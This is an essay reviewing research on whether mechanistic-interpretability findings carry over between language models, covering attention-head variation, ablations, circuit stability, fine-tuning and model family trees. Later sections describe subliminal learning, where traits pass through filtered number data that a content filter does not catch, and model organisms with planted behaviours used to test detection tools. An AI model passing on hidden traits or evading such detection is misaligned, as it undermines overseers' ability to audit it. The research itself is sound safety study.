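Sean Trott's experiment in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* shows how much a single type of head varies when only the seed changes. He used nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and examined all 36 networks at 16 points in training. He gave them sentences from ten English stories and calculated a score for every attention head:

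R = [A(2, 1) + A(3, 2) + … + A(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A(i, j) is the share of attention that the head gives to token j when processing token i. A head that always attends to the previous token has a score of 1.

The highest score in each network rose sharply around step 1,000 of training, after about 2 billion tokens. The score curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between networks of different sizes. In larger networks, the scores began rising slightly earlier, rose more steeply and peaked higher. The heads' positions were much less consistent, both between seeds and between sizes.

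The correlations are less impressive than they look, because they depend on when the curves rise, not how high. Two networks could have a correlation of 1 even if one peaked at 0.4 and the other at 0.9. If two curves jumped from 0 to 1 in a single step, one at the twelfth of the 16 points and the other at the thirteenth, their correlation would be 0.86. Averages of 0.95 and above therefore suggest that the networks formed these heads at nearly the same time, but show little else about them.

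Trott did not ablate any heads, so the experiment cannot show whether the networks use them in the same way, or at all. He acknowledges this and calls the heads putative. All the networks trained on the same data with the same batch size, which may partly explain the shared timing.

Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, found similar development across four seeds of a much smaller model, a two-layer transformer with 16 attention heads and no MLPs. They measured how small changes to each head's weights affect each prediction. A head probably helps to predict a certain token if the changes that make that token less likely also tend to worsen the model's predictions overall. Each token had 16 measurements, one per head, and they plotted tokens with similar measurements close together.

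During training, tokens that complete a repeated sequence separated from the rest, which reflects the formation of the induction circuit. Spaces and line breaks also formed their own group, which the team traced to a previously unknown structure for counting them. The plots developed similarly for all four seeds. This method goes beyond comparing attention patterns because it depends on what happens when the weights change. But the comparison between seeds is largely visual, and it doesn't test whether removing matching heads has matching effects.

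### Removing the same kinds of heads in three models

Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ablated attention heads in three models that differ in more than their random seed. Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are transformers built by different developers and trained on different data. OLMoE was trained on data similar to OLMo's but is a *mixture-of-experts* model, and each of its layers sends a token through only 8 of 64 small subnetworks. It uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, so all three models have about a billion active parameters.

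Xu selected heads by their attention patterns. For example, a head counts as name-moving if, at the end of the prompt, it attends much more to the right name than to the wrong one. Xu then replaced the selected heads' output with its average over the prompts and measured how often the model's first choice for the next word was still right. The changes in accuracy on the indirect-object task, in percentage points, were as follows.

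| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 90.4% | 87.8% | 58.6% |
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-moving heads | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Subject-inhibiting heads | −33 | −32 | +1 |

Previous-token heads mattered most in Pythia, subject-inhibiting heads in OLMo and name-moving heads in OLMoE. Pythia doesn't need its previous-token heads for every task, since removing them did not affect its ability to choose a later year. Induction heads hardly mattered in any of the three models, although they belong to the original circuit in GPT-2 small. A component can therefore recur in many networks without being important for the same task in each.

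As a control, Xu removed ten random sets of the same number of heads from the same layers. Removing random sets lowered OLMo's performance by an average of 7 points, compared with 32 for the subject-inhibiting heads, and OLMoE's by less than 1 point, compared with 18 for the name-moving heads. These differences make it unlikely that removing an arbitrary set of heads from those layers would have had the same effect.

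The control gave weaker support in one of the other tasks, continuing sequences such as the days of the week. OLMo lost 81 points without the five heads Xu had selected, all in the first layer, but it lost 58 points on average when random sets of heads were removed from that layer instead. Removing almost any heads there seems to disrupt the model.

In another task, the model reads which cities two people live in and must recall one person's city. Xu selected five heads in Pythia that attend to the right city, and removing them raised accuracy from 49 to 86 per cent. Four of the five mainly attend to the first token of the text, and their output seems to have interfered with the task. Experiments that measure only attention therefore call for caution, because heads that appear to perform a task can make the model worse at it.

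### How different are the three models?

In the task about cities, previous-token heads were the most important type in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them reduced performance by 32 and 38 points respectively. Xu therefore overstates the results in concluding that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model share a most important type of head with a similar effect.

The results for the indirect-object task also depend on how Xu measured performance. OLMoE scored the right name above the wrong one in 99.6 per cent of prompts, but in about 41 per cent it scored some other word, such as a function word, above both names. Removing its subject-inhibiting heads hardly changed its accuracy, but reduced the right name's average lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. On this evidence, subject-inhibiting heads contribute to the task in all three models, so the models look more alike than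 they do in the table.

Ablation can also hide components that have a backup. If either of two pathways is enough to produce the right answer, removing one has no effect, and a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Something like this happens in Pythia. Removing the name-moving heads alone slightly improved its accuracy, and removing the subject-inhibiting heads alone lowered it by 33 points. Removing both lowered it by 53 points, and the model then scored the wrong name higher than the right one on average. This may partly explain why Tigges and colleagues found name-moving heads to be major contributors in the Pythia family, while Xu classed them as having the right attention pattern but no causal role.

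Another problem is Xu's report that GPT-2 small cannot do the task. In Xu's results, it gets 13 per cent of the prompts right and prefers the right name in only 57 per cent, where guessing would give 50. But researchers first mapped the circuit in this model. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, also included the task for GPT-2 small, and they tested each model only on tasks that it does reasonably well. If something in Xu's prompts or scoring caused the low figures, it could have affected the other models' results too.

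Xu's paper is a small, single-author preprint that uses one trained copy of each model, so it cannot show whether the differences come from the training recipes or would also appear between copies of Pythia 1B trained from different seeds. It is good evidence that removing a given kind of head can have completely different effects in different models, but much weaker evidence that the models use different algorithms.

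### Agreement within and between model families

*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, a workshop paper at ICLR 2026, found a sharper contrast between model families. It used interventions to study how transformers with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters compare two numbers. Qwen models of different sizes had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads wrote the information needed for the answer. In models from other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components.

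This fits the results for Pythia, where the same types of heads recurred at different sizes. It also shows why such results are weak evidence about other developers' models. A researcher could have found the same circuit in every available size of Qwen and still been wrong to expect it in another family. Number comparison is a simple task that all the models perform accurately, so the differences are not just due to some models being unable to do it.

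Whether a circuit is concentrated or spread out may depend on the task as much as on the model family. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) examines how a cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer, can change a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. In the model families it compares, a small set of heads in the middle and late layers transmits the cue, though the heads' exact positions differ between families. On this task, a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters had a much more spread-out mechanism than the other models.

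Tasks that use similar circuits in one network can also do so in another, even if the circuits are in different places. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses gradient analysis to group 12 tasks by the similarity of their circuits. The groups were almost the same in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M. In both models, for example, factual recall tasks formed one group and subject-verb agreement tasks formed another. But the heads that contribute to many kinds of tasks were in the first three layers of GPT-2 small and in the middle and later layers of Pythia-160M. A researcher could have extrapolated the grouping from one model to the other, but not the location of these heads.

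### Different circuits inside one network

Comparisons between networks usually assume that each network has one circuit for a task. Rai and colleagues tested this assumption in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, for instance using three names instead of two in the indirect-object task or changing active sentences to passive. They found a circuit for each variant and tested whether it was still faithful on another variant in the same model. They counted a failure only if the circuit did worse than the other variant's own circuit by more than the expected sampling noise.

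Of 136 pairs of variants, only 43 had circuits that each worked on the other variant. In 86 pairs only one of the circuits did, and in the remaining 7 neither did. Results were particularly poor on the indirect-object task, where both circuits worked on the other variant in only 3 of 21 pairs. A faithfulness score of 1 means that a circuit does as well as the full model. In a task where the model has to look up which object is in which box, Qwen's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth object.

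Sequence completion, the task that induction heads perform, was the exception. All nine pairs, three in each model, worked in both directions. The test was less demanding because this task had only three variants, but the result fits the view that induction is unusually stable.

A faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues gave Llama an equal mixture of addition problems and questions about boxes, and searched for a single circuit. It had a faithfulness score of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. The circuit they found from addition problems alone scored −0.17 on boxes, worse than a baseline with the whole circuit removed. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28 per cent were in both the addition circuit and the circuit found from box questions alone, 15 per cent were only in the addition circuit, and 55 per cent were only in the boxes circuit. The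 search had combined two mechanisms, which could not be detected from the faithfulness scores. Two networks' circuits for a task may therefore look different because they mix the same mechanisms in different proportions.

### Different circuits with the same function

Circuits can also look different when the computation is the same. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, gave five Pythia models sequences such as A B C D … A B C, which the model should continue with D. They drew the tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and added a control set with a natural mixture. They ran three circuit searches per model for each of these five conditions, which gave 75 circuits.

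The circuits for different token-frequency bands had different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But repeated searches with the same kind of tokens also produced different circuits, and connections found in only one band's circuit helped on the others too. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands were enough alone to recover at least 99 per cent of the circuits' performance. Internal activations were interchangeable when swapped between runs with rare and common tokens.

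Makou and colleagues suggest that the search method picks one of many sets of connections that would work equally well. The method removes connections that seem to have little effect, and if two connections can replace each other, a small difference in the data may decide which one it keeps. Calling the result "the circuit" is then misleading, because the model has several circuits that pass the same test.

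The tests could have been too weak to find a real difference, so the team also trained small transformers on a task with two rules. One cue required the model to copy a token from the prompt, and another required it to answer from memory. Ablations showed that six of the models used different components for the two rules, and the tests detected the difference in all six. The tests might still miss very small effects, or differences in how a single component handles rare and common tokens.

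These findings are compatible with those of Rai and colleagues, who changed the structure of the prompts and not just how common the words were. But Makou and colleagues conclude that structural differences between circuits are not enough to show that the mechanisms differ, while Rai and colleagues use such differences as supporting evidence. Rai and colleagues measured overlap, the number of shared connections divided by the number that occur in either circuit. Median overlap was lowest, at 0.45, for pairs of variants where neither circuit worked on the other variant. It was 0.54 for pairs where both did and 0.55 for pairs where only one did, so the median does not separate these two kinds of pairs. Testing a circuit on the other variant is a more direct check than measuring overlap.

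Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) report in *Certified Circuits* that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can change which circuit a search finds. They propose running the search on many random subsets of the examples and keeping only the components it selects consistently. They can then guarantee, with high confidence, that these components would still be selected after a certain number of changes to the examples. In GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits for language tasks had up to 80 per cent fewer connections, with the same or better accuracy. The method removes one source of accidental differences before researchers compare networks, but its guarantee does not extend to a second network.

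### What a difference between networks has to exceed

The variation within one network provides a baseline for judging differences between networks. Suppose removing the previous-token heads lowers one network's score by 20 to 80 points, depending on the task's wording. A 30-point drop in a second network, measured with one wording, is then no evidence that the two networks work differently. Xu's control with random heads shows that the selected heads matter in a given model, but not that two models differ more than one model does across versions of the task.

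Researchers can easily measure this baseline within a network by testing the circuit for one set of prompts on another. They cannot test Pythia's circuit in OLMo this way, because the two models' heads do not correspond. They could instead remove each type of head in both models, using many versions of the task and several seeds, and check whether the results vary more between the models than within each one. None of the comparisons between model families described here included this test.

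*Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) argues that researchers have not settled whether universality is strong or weak because they have not systematically measured how similar components are across models. It therefore compares attention heads across repeated training runs of the same architecture. Its example is a language model trained on data about a disease. A circuit found in one such model may reflect the random initial weights, so researchers should not treat it as an account of the disease unless it recurs in other runs.

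### Which description should match?

Whether two circuits count as the same depends on how detailed the description is and on which of Trott's five kinds of correspondence researchers require. "Both networks copy the name that appears only once" is true of practically any network that does the indirect-object task, so it adds little to the fact that both succeed. "Both networks use the third head in layer nine" would usually be false even for two seeds of the same model. Useful claims are in between, such as that both networks have heads that suppress the repeated name and other heads that copy the remaining one. Such a claim could be false, and if it is true, researchers know what to look for in the next network.

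In *What, Where, and How*, Wilam (2026) studied two language models for programming, Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. For each of 58 Python and 57 Rust constructs, such as loops, Wilam looked for neurons that were active in every prompt containing the construct. Wilam then excluded neurons that were also active when the construct's keyword appeared in another role, such as in a comment, and calculated what share remained.

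The ranking of constructs by their share of dedicated neurons was broadly similar in the two models, with rank correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. But the share peaked around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 and 7 in DeepSeek, and the number of active neurons grew differently from layer to layer. Wilam concludes that universality is a property of what networks represent, not of how they organise their computation. Two models are too few for such a general conclusion, and the measure shows which constructs have dedicated neurons, not how the models process them. The result does show that whether two networks have the same circuits can depend on which features of the circuits are compared.

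How much detail a researcher needs depends on what she wants to do with the finding. Knowing that most transformers have induction heads can be enough to decide where to begin in an unfamiliar model. But if she wants to disable a mechanism in that model, she needs to know which heads to remove and what else would compensate for them. She can't reliably infer this from the experiments on separately trained networks, so she has to examine the model itself.

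## Networks that do share an ancestor

Developers often make a new language model by copying the weights of an existing one, the base model, and training it further on other data, rather than starting from random weights. This is called fine-tuning. Two models fine-tuned from the same base literally share an ancestor, and any circuit that both have kept from it is homologous. Researchers can extrapolate from one model to the other much as biologists do between related species, provided that fine-tuning has left the circuit in place.

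### What fine-tuned models inherit

In one early test, a circuit survived fine-tuning with the same components in the same places. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, told models which objects were in seven boxes and then asked about one box, with prompts such as "Box F contains the". They compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it, two of them on the same arithmetic data. Of those two, Goat was trained with LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small addition to them, and FLoat was trained without it.

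In Llama-7B, the team found 72 attention heads that were enough to match the whole model's accuracy. These heads locate where the box was mentioned in the list, pass that position to the end of the prompt, and fetch the object there. The team then kept the same 72 heads in each descendant and replaced the output of each remaining head with its average.

| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
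|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna | Conversations with users | 67% | 65% |
| Goat | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads had an accuracy of about zero. Copying activations from the fine-tuned models into Llama-7B also improved its performance, without any rotation to align the coordinates. Separately trained networks seldom match this closely, even when they differ only in their random seed.

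The arithmetic models had changed as well. When Prakash and colleagues searched for the circuit in Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72. A researcher who knew only the Llama circuit would have been right about what these models inherited but missed more than half of the heads involved.

How much a descendant keeps depends on its training. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) asked whether thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, had learned new ways of reasoning or only when to use those of their base model. They built hybrids in which the base model writes the text and the thinking model runs alongside it. Whenever the two would choose different next tokens, the hybrid identifies the kind of reasoning step the thinking model is taking, such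 as checking a result, and adds a vector to the base model's activations that should trigger the same kind of step.

The hybrids closed about 76 per cent of the accuracy gap between base and thinking model when the thinking model was trained by reinforcement, from rewards for its own attempts. They closed only 11 per cent when it was trained by distillation, which here means imitating text written by another model. Three of the nine thinking models descend from the same base, Qwen2.5-32B, so ancestry cannot explain why their results differ. Averaged over three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrid closed 68 per cent of the gap for the model trained by reinforcement, 20 per cent for the distilled one, and 20 per cent for the one trained in both ways.

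The thinking model determines when and how strongly to intervene, so a hybrid's success is not due to the base model alone. But the interventions did not work without suitable vectors. With random vectors of the same length, two of the reinforcement hybrids did worse than their base models. The low figure for distilled models is harder to interpret, because Venhoff and colleagues may have failed to find the right vectors.

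### Traits that pass through unrelated data

These studies show what fine-tuned models retain, but testing whether common origin matters requires an experiment that varies it. The closest are the experiments on *subliminal learning* that Alex Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, describe the main design:

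1. The experimenters give a model a trait, for example by instructing it to love owls. This model is the teacher.
2. The teacher continues sequences of numbers, and a filter removes any answer that refers to the trait.
3. The experimenters fine-tune another model, the student, on the remaining sequences.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a student model came to prefer owls although the training data from its teacher contained only numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that this happened only if the teacher and student shared a base model or already behaved alike.

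Vo and colleagues ran a version of the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Their teachers mentioned owls in every answer to a set of questions about choosing an animal, while the base model mentioned them in none of 300 answers. Students trained on the teachers' numbers mentioned owls in 55.6 per cent of answers. The team then trained fresh copies of the base model on the students' numbers, and continued this way for ten generations. By the tenth, the rate had fallen to 21.1 per cent, an average drop of about a tenth per generation after the first.

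The team chose two of the three original teachers because they produced many usable sequences, so these rates may not be typical. A student can also inherit changes that don't show in its behaviour. When Vo and colleagues removed the model's standard opening instructions, students in the tenth generation stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted in the teachers' direction.

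It is also unclear exactly what the students learn. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that if a teacher loves owls, the student may acquire either the preference or just the concept of an owl.

### Why a common starting point helps

The usual explanation is that training a student on the teacher's outputs pulls its weights towards the teacher's. Suppose that both models start with the same weights and that learning the trait changes the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. For an unrelated input, let g be the list of numbers that show how strongly the output responds to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately g · Δ. One training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

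δ = η (g · Δ) g

where η is a small positive number. The dot product of the two changes is

Δ · δ = η (g · Δ)²

A square cannot be negative, so no input moves the student in the opposite direction to the teacher.

For example, suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and learning the trait raises the teacher's a by 0.2 and leaves b unchanged. For two unrelated inputs, the outputs are 2a + b and a − 2b, so the teacher's outputs rise by 0.4 and 0.2. The student's weight changes are proportional to 0.4 × (2, 1) = (0.8, 0.4) and 0.2 × (1, −2) = (0.2, −0.4). These add up to (1, 0), so the student also raises a and leaves b unchanged, though with real inputs the unwanted changes rarely cancel exactly.

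If the student starts from different weights, its outputs differ from the teacher's mostly because the two are different networks, and only slightly because of the trait. The dot product can then be negative. Even if the student moved in the direction Δ, the same weights might do something else in its network.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar argument to a small classifier of handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network has auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise digits, and the student learns only to copy the teacher's auxiliary outputs for random noise. Li, Ying and colleagues report that the student then recognises digits considerably better than chance, but only if it starts from the same initial weights as the teacher.

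The formula covers a single small step, but real training takes many. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) found that, in the same digit experiment, the agreement between the two directions was weak but stayed positive throughout training, and that it contributed to what the student learned.

In language models, Blank and colleagues found that an instruction to love an animal works largely like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector. Undoing the student's change along that vector removed more than half of the trait-related behaviour. They think transfer between models is weak because different models represent the same concept with different directions. Steering a model towards a trait generally made it better at predicting the numbers generated by a teacher with the same base model and trait,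 but steering OLMo this way made it worse at predicting the numbers generated by a Qwen teacher.

*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that subliminal learning requires teacher and student to have the same internal links between a trait and its side effects on unrelated outputs. If training on similar data produced the same links in every network, separately trained models could pass traits to each other in this way. Weak transfer between them is therefore evidence that the links are not universal.

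In principle, a teacher and student could be similar enough for the trait to transfer without sharing an ancestor. A copy of the teacher's base model with its neurons reordered would learn the trait just as well, because reordering changes neither the model's outputs nor how training changes them. Networks without a common ancestor would have to converge extremely closely to have the same effect, whereas copying the weights guarantees it.

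### Varying what teacher and student share

Models built from the same base model share several things, including its initial weights, its training data and everything it learned. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) separated some of these by using Pythia and OLMo models with known training histories. It compared students of teachers that preferred a certain animal with control students that had learned from a neutral model's numbers. The table shows how many students were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median gain in probability among those students.

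| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia: same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia: initial weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia: data order, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia: neither | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo: same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo: initial weights, but not text collection | 37% | 2.1 |
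| OLMo: text collection, but not initial weights | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo: neither | 37% | 2.5 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row shows more transfer than chance would produce. Between Pythia and OLMo, for instance, 774 students beat every control, while chance would produce more than 229 such students only 5 per cent of the time. Transfer therefore does not require a common origin, contrary to what the earlier experiments suggested. But a common origin makes a large difference, since transfer was by far the strongest within a single model.

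The results also show that the kind of ancestor matters. Two networks that share only their random initial weights have an untrained common ancestor. Sharing those weights helped transfer in Pythia but made no clear difference in OLMo. Sharing a trained base model helps transfer much more, though not at every stage of the base model's training. Early in Pythia's training, little of a teacher's preference transferred to a student made from the same version of the model, even when the teacher had learned that preference almost perfectly.

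The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often required so much training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text. In practice, developers who distil models may therefore see weaker transfer.

Tang and colleagues also trained students on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Traits then passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in the main comparison, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. However, these probabilities include those for animal names, so the student may simply be learning the trait from those names. In a variant that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, excluding animal names almost eliminated transfer from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some transfer remained when teacher and student came from the same model. Most of the information that passed between different models probably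 had an ordinary meaning, and transferring such information does not require a common ancestor.

### Inheritance without shared weights

A language model can acquire traits from models that are not its ancestors, much as bacteria acquire genes from distant relatives. The distilled thinking models, for example, have weights from Qwen or Llama but learned their style of reasoning from text generated by DeepSeek-R1. Tang and colleagues cite two other 2026 studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even though the experimenters had filtered the text.

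A model can therefore get its weights from one model and a trait from another. In the ten generations that Vo and colleagues trained, every student started with the original base model's weights and got its interest in owls from numbers generated by the previous generation. Developers deliberately train models on synthetic text and also use web pages, which increasingly contain text by other models, so they may not know all the sources of a model's traits.

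If two models have the same unusual habit, a researcher cannot conclude that they share a base model, because one may have learned the habit from text the other generated. For the same reason, two models with different bases are not necessarily independent.

### Family trees of language models

Many developers do not disclose how they trained their models, so researchers have tried to infer the relationships from the models' outputs. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, borrowed a method from population genetics. They treat each model as a population, each prompt as a gene, and each possible next token as a variant of that gene. If P₁(t|c) and P₂(t|c) are the probabilities that two models continue prompt c with token t, the models' similarity is

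S = Σ P₁(t|c) × P₂(t|c) / √(Σ P₁(t|c)² × Σ P₂(t|c)²)

where each sum covers all prompts and tokens. The distance between the models is −log S. Suppose there is one prompt with two possible continuations, and that three models choose the first with probabilities 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1. The distance between the first two models is 0.06, and between the first and the third it is 1.06. A standard algorithm then arranges the models in a tree so that distances along the branches match these values as closely as possible.

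The team estimated the probabilities by running each model 32 times on each of 128 prompts. They tested the method on five models whose descent from Mistral 7B is public. The method recovered the true tree with mathematical prompts, but with programming prompts it got only the branches right and misplaced the root. Among 111 open models and 45 closed ones, most of the known families formed clusters.

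But the tree mixed OPT, Pythia and one of the Falcon models together, although they do not descend from one another. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the models' training data, since each learned from its own version of Common Crawl, a large web collection. The distances measure how similarly models complete text, and common descent is only one possible reason for similar completions. The tree also places every model at the end of a branch, even though some, such as Mistral 7B, are ancestors of others and still in use.

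The distances did help to predict benchmark scores. For families the team had left out when fitting the prediction, the average correlation between predicted and true scores was 0.68. That is useful for estimating ability, but two models with the same score can have different circuits, so this tree is not yet the phylogeny of mechanisms that Trott hopes for.

### Counting models that agree

Yax and colleagues left out whole model families because related models tend to have similar scores. Testing a prediction on a close relative of the models used to fit it would overstate its accuracy.

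The biologist Joseph Felsenstein described the problem in 1985. Suppose 20 related species are large and breed slowly, while 20 species from another group are small and breed fast. A standard statistical test would treat these as 40 independent observations and find a strong association between size and breeding speed. But each group may have inherited both traits from its own ancestor, which would leave only one difference to explain. Felsenstein proposed comparing pairs of close relatives to see whether the two traits had changed together since each pair separated, because the changes in one pair are independent of those in another.

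A simple formula shows how much the number of related cases can mislead. If every two of n results have the same correlation ρ, their average is about as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. Twenty models with a common base and a correlation of 0.8 count as about 1.2 independent models. Adding more descendants of the same base can never raise this above 1.25. Ten models from each of two unrelated bases count as about 2.4. The value of 0.8 is invented, and nobody has measured it for circuits.

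Whether models count as independent evidence depends on the claim. Prakash and colleagues compared Llama-7B with three models fine-tuned from it, which inherited its 72-head circuit. The four models are one observation of whether networks tend to form this circuit, but they provide three observations of whether it survives fine-tuning, or slightly fewer, because Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on the same data.

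The finding about reinforcement learning also has a narrower basis than it seems. All four thinking models trained with it descend from Qwen2.5 models and come from one project, Open-Reasoner-Zero. They differ in size, but we can't tell from them whether another developer's base model would already contain so much of the reasoning. The same limitation applies to circuits that match across several sizes of Qwen.

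Even researchers who look for independent models can be wrong about where the models came from. A published set of Pythia variants was supposed to have different initial weights, but Tang and colleagues discovered that the initial weights were the same and had to train new variants.

### AI model organisms with a common base

Common descent can justify extrapolating a mechanism from one model to another if their ancestor had it, but safety researchers are often interested in mechanisms that a model acquired later. They test interpretability methods on AI model organisms, usually made by fine-tuning an ordinary model to plant a behaviour, and check whether the methods can detect that behaviour. These tests are informative only if naturally occurring behaviours are about as easy to detect as planted ones.

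In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 AI model organisms from two small base models, OLMo2-1B and gemma-3-1b-it. They planted three harmless behaviours: believing false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian food, and bringing up submarines in conversations about the military. For each behaviour they used up to seven training methods. They trained some versions on example conversations, and others on documents describing the behaviour or on pairs of better and worse answers. In the most realistic method, they altered part of the data that OLMo's developers had used to refine the original model.

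A behaviour that a model shows more often may be easier to detect, so the team adjusted the training until different versions showed it about equally often. Even then, ease of detection varied widely between versions with the same base model and behaviour. The most realistic versions were usually among the hardest to interpret. The effect of the other training methods on detection depended on the behaviour and sometimes on the base model. Changing only the source of the training data also had a large effect.

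The order of the data made little difference, which suggests that randomness in training does not explain the variation. However, the team tested this only for the false beliefs about cakes, which were hard to detect in almost every version.

Szablewski and colleagues also trained 96 students on text from models that showed the behaviours. They gave each student a different base model from its teacher to avoid subliminal learning. *Activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, identified the behaviour 41.1 per cent of the time in the original AI model organisms, but only 16.3 per cent in their students. The team suggests that fine-tuning on unnatural text leaves traces that make the original models easier to interpret, and that students do not inherit these traces because they learn from the teacher's ordinary answers.

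All the OLMo versions have a common ancestor, but it did not have the planted submarine behaviour. Each version acquired that behaviour after it separated from the others, so any similarity in how they represent it is convergence. A researcher therefore has reason to expect the same inherited circuits in all of them, but not the same mechanism for the planted behaviour. A detection method that works on one version may fail on another, and a behaviour that arose by accident may have a different mechanism from the planted ones.

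The models in this study were small and their behaviours harmless, so detection may vary more or less in larger models with dangerous behaviours. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on AI model organisms built in many ways, including by distillation. Most of the successful detections also depended on comparing a model's activations with those of its base model, and many of the most advanced models have no suitable base model.
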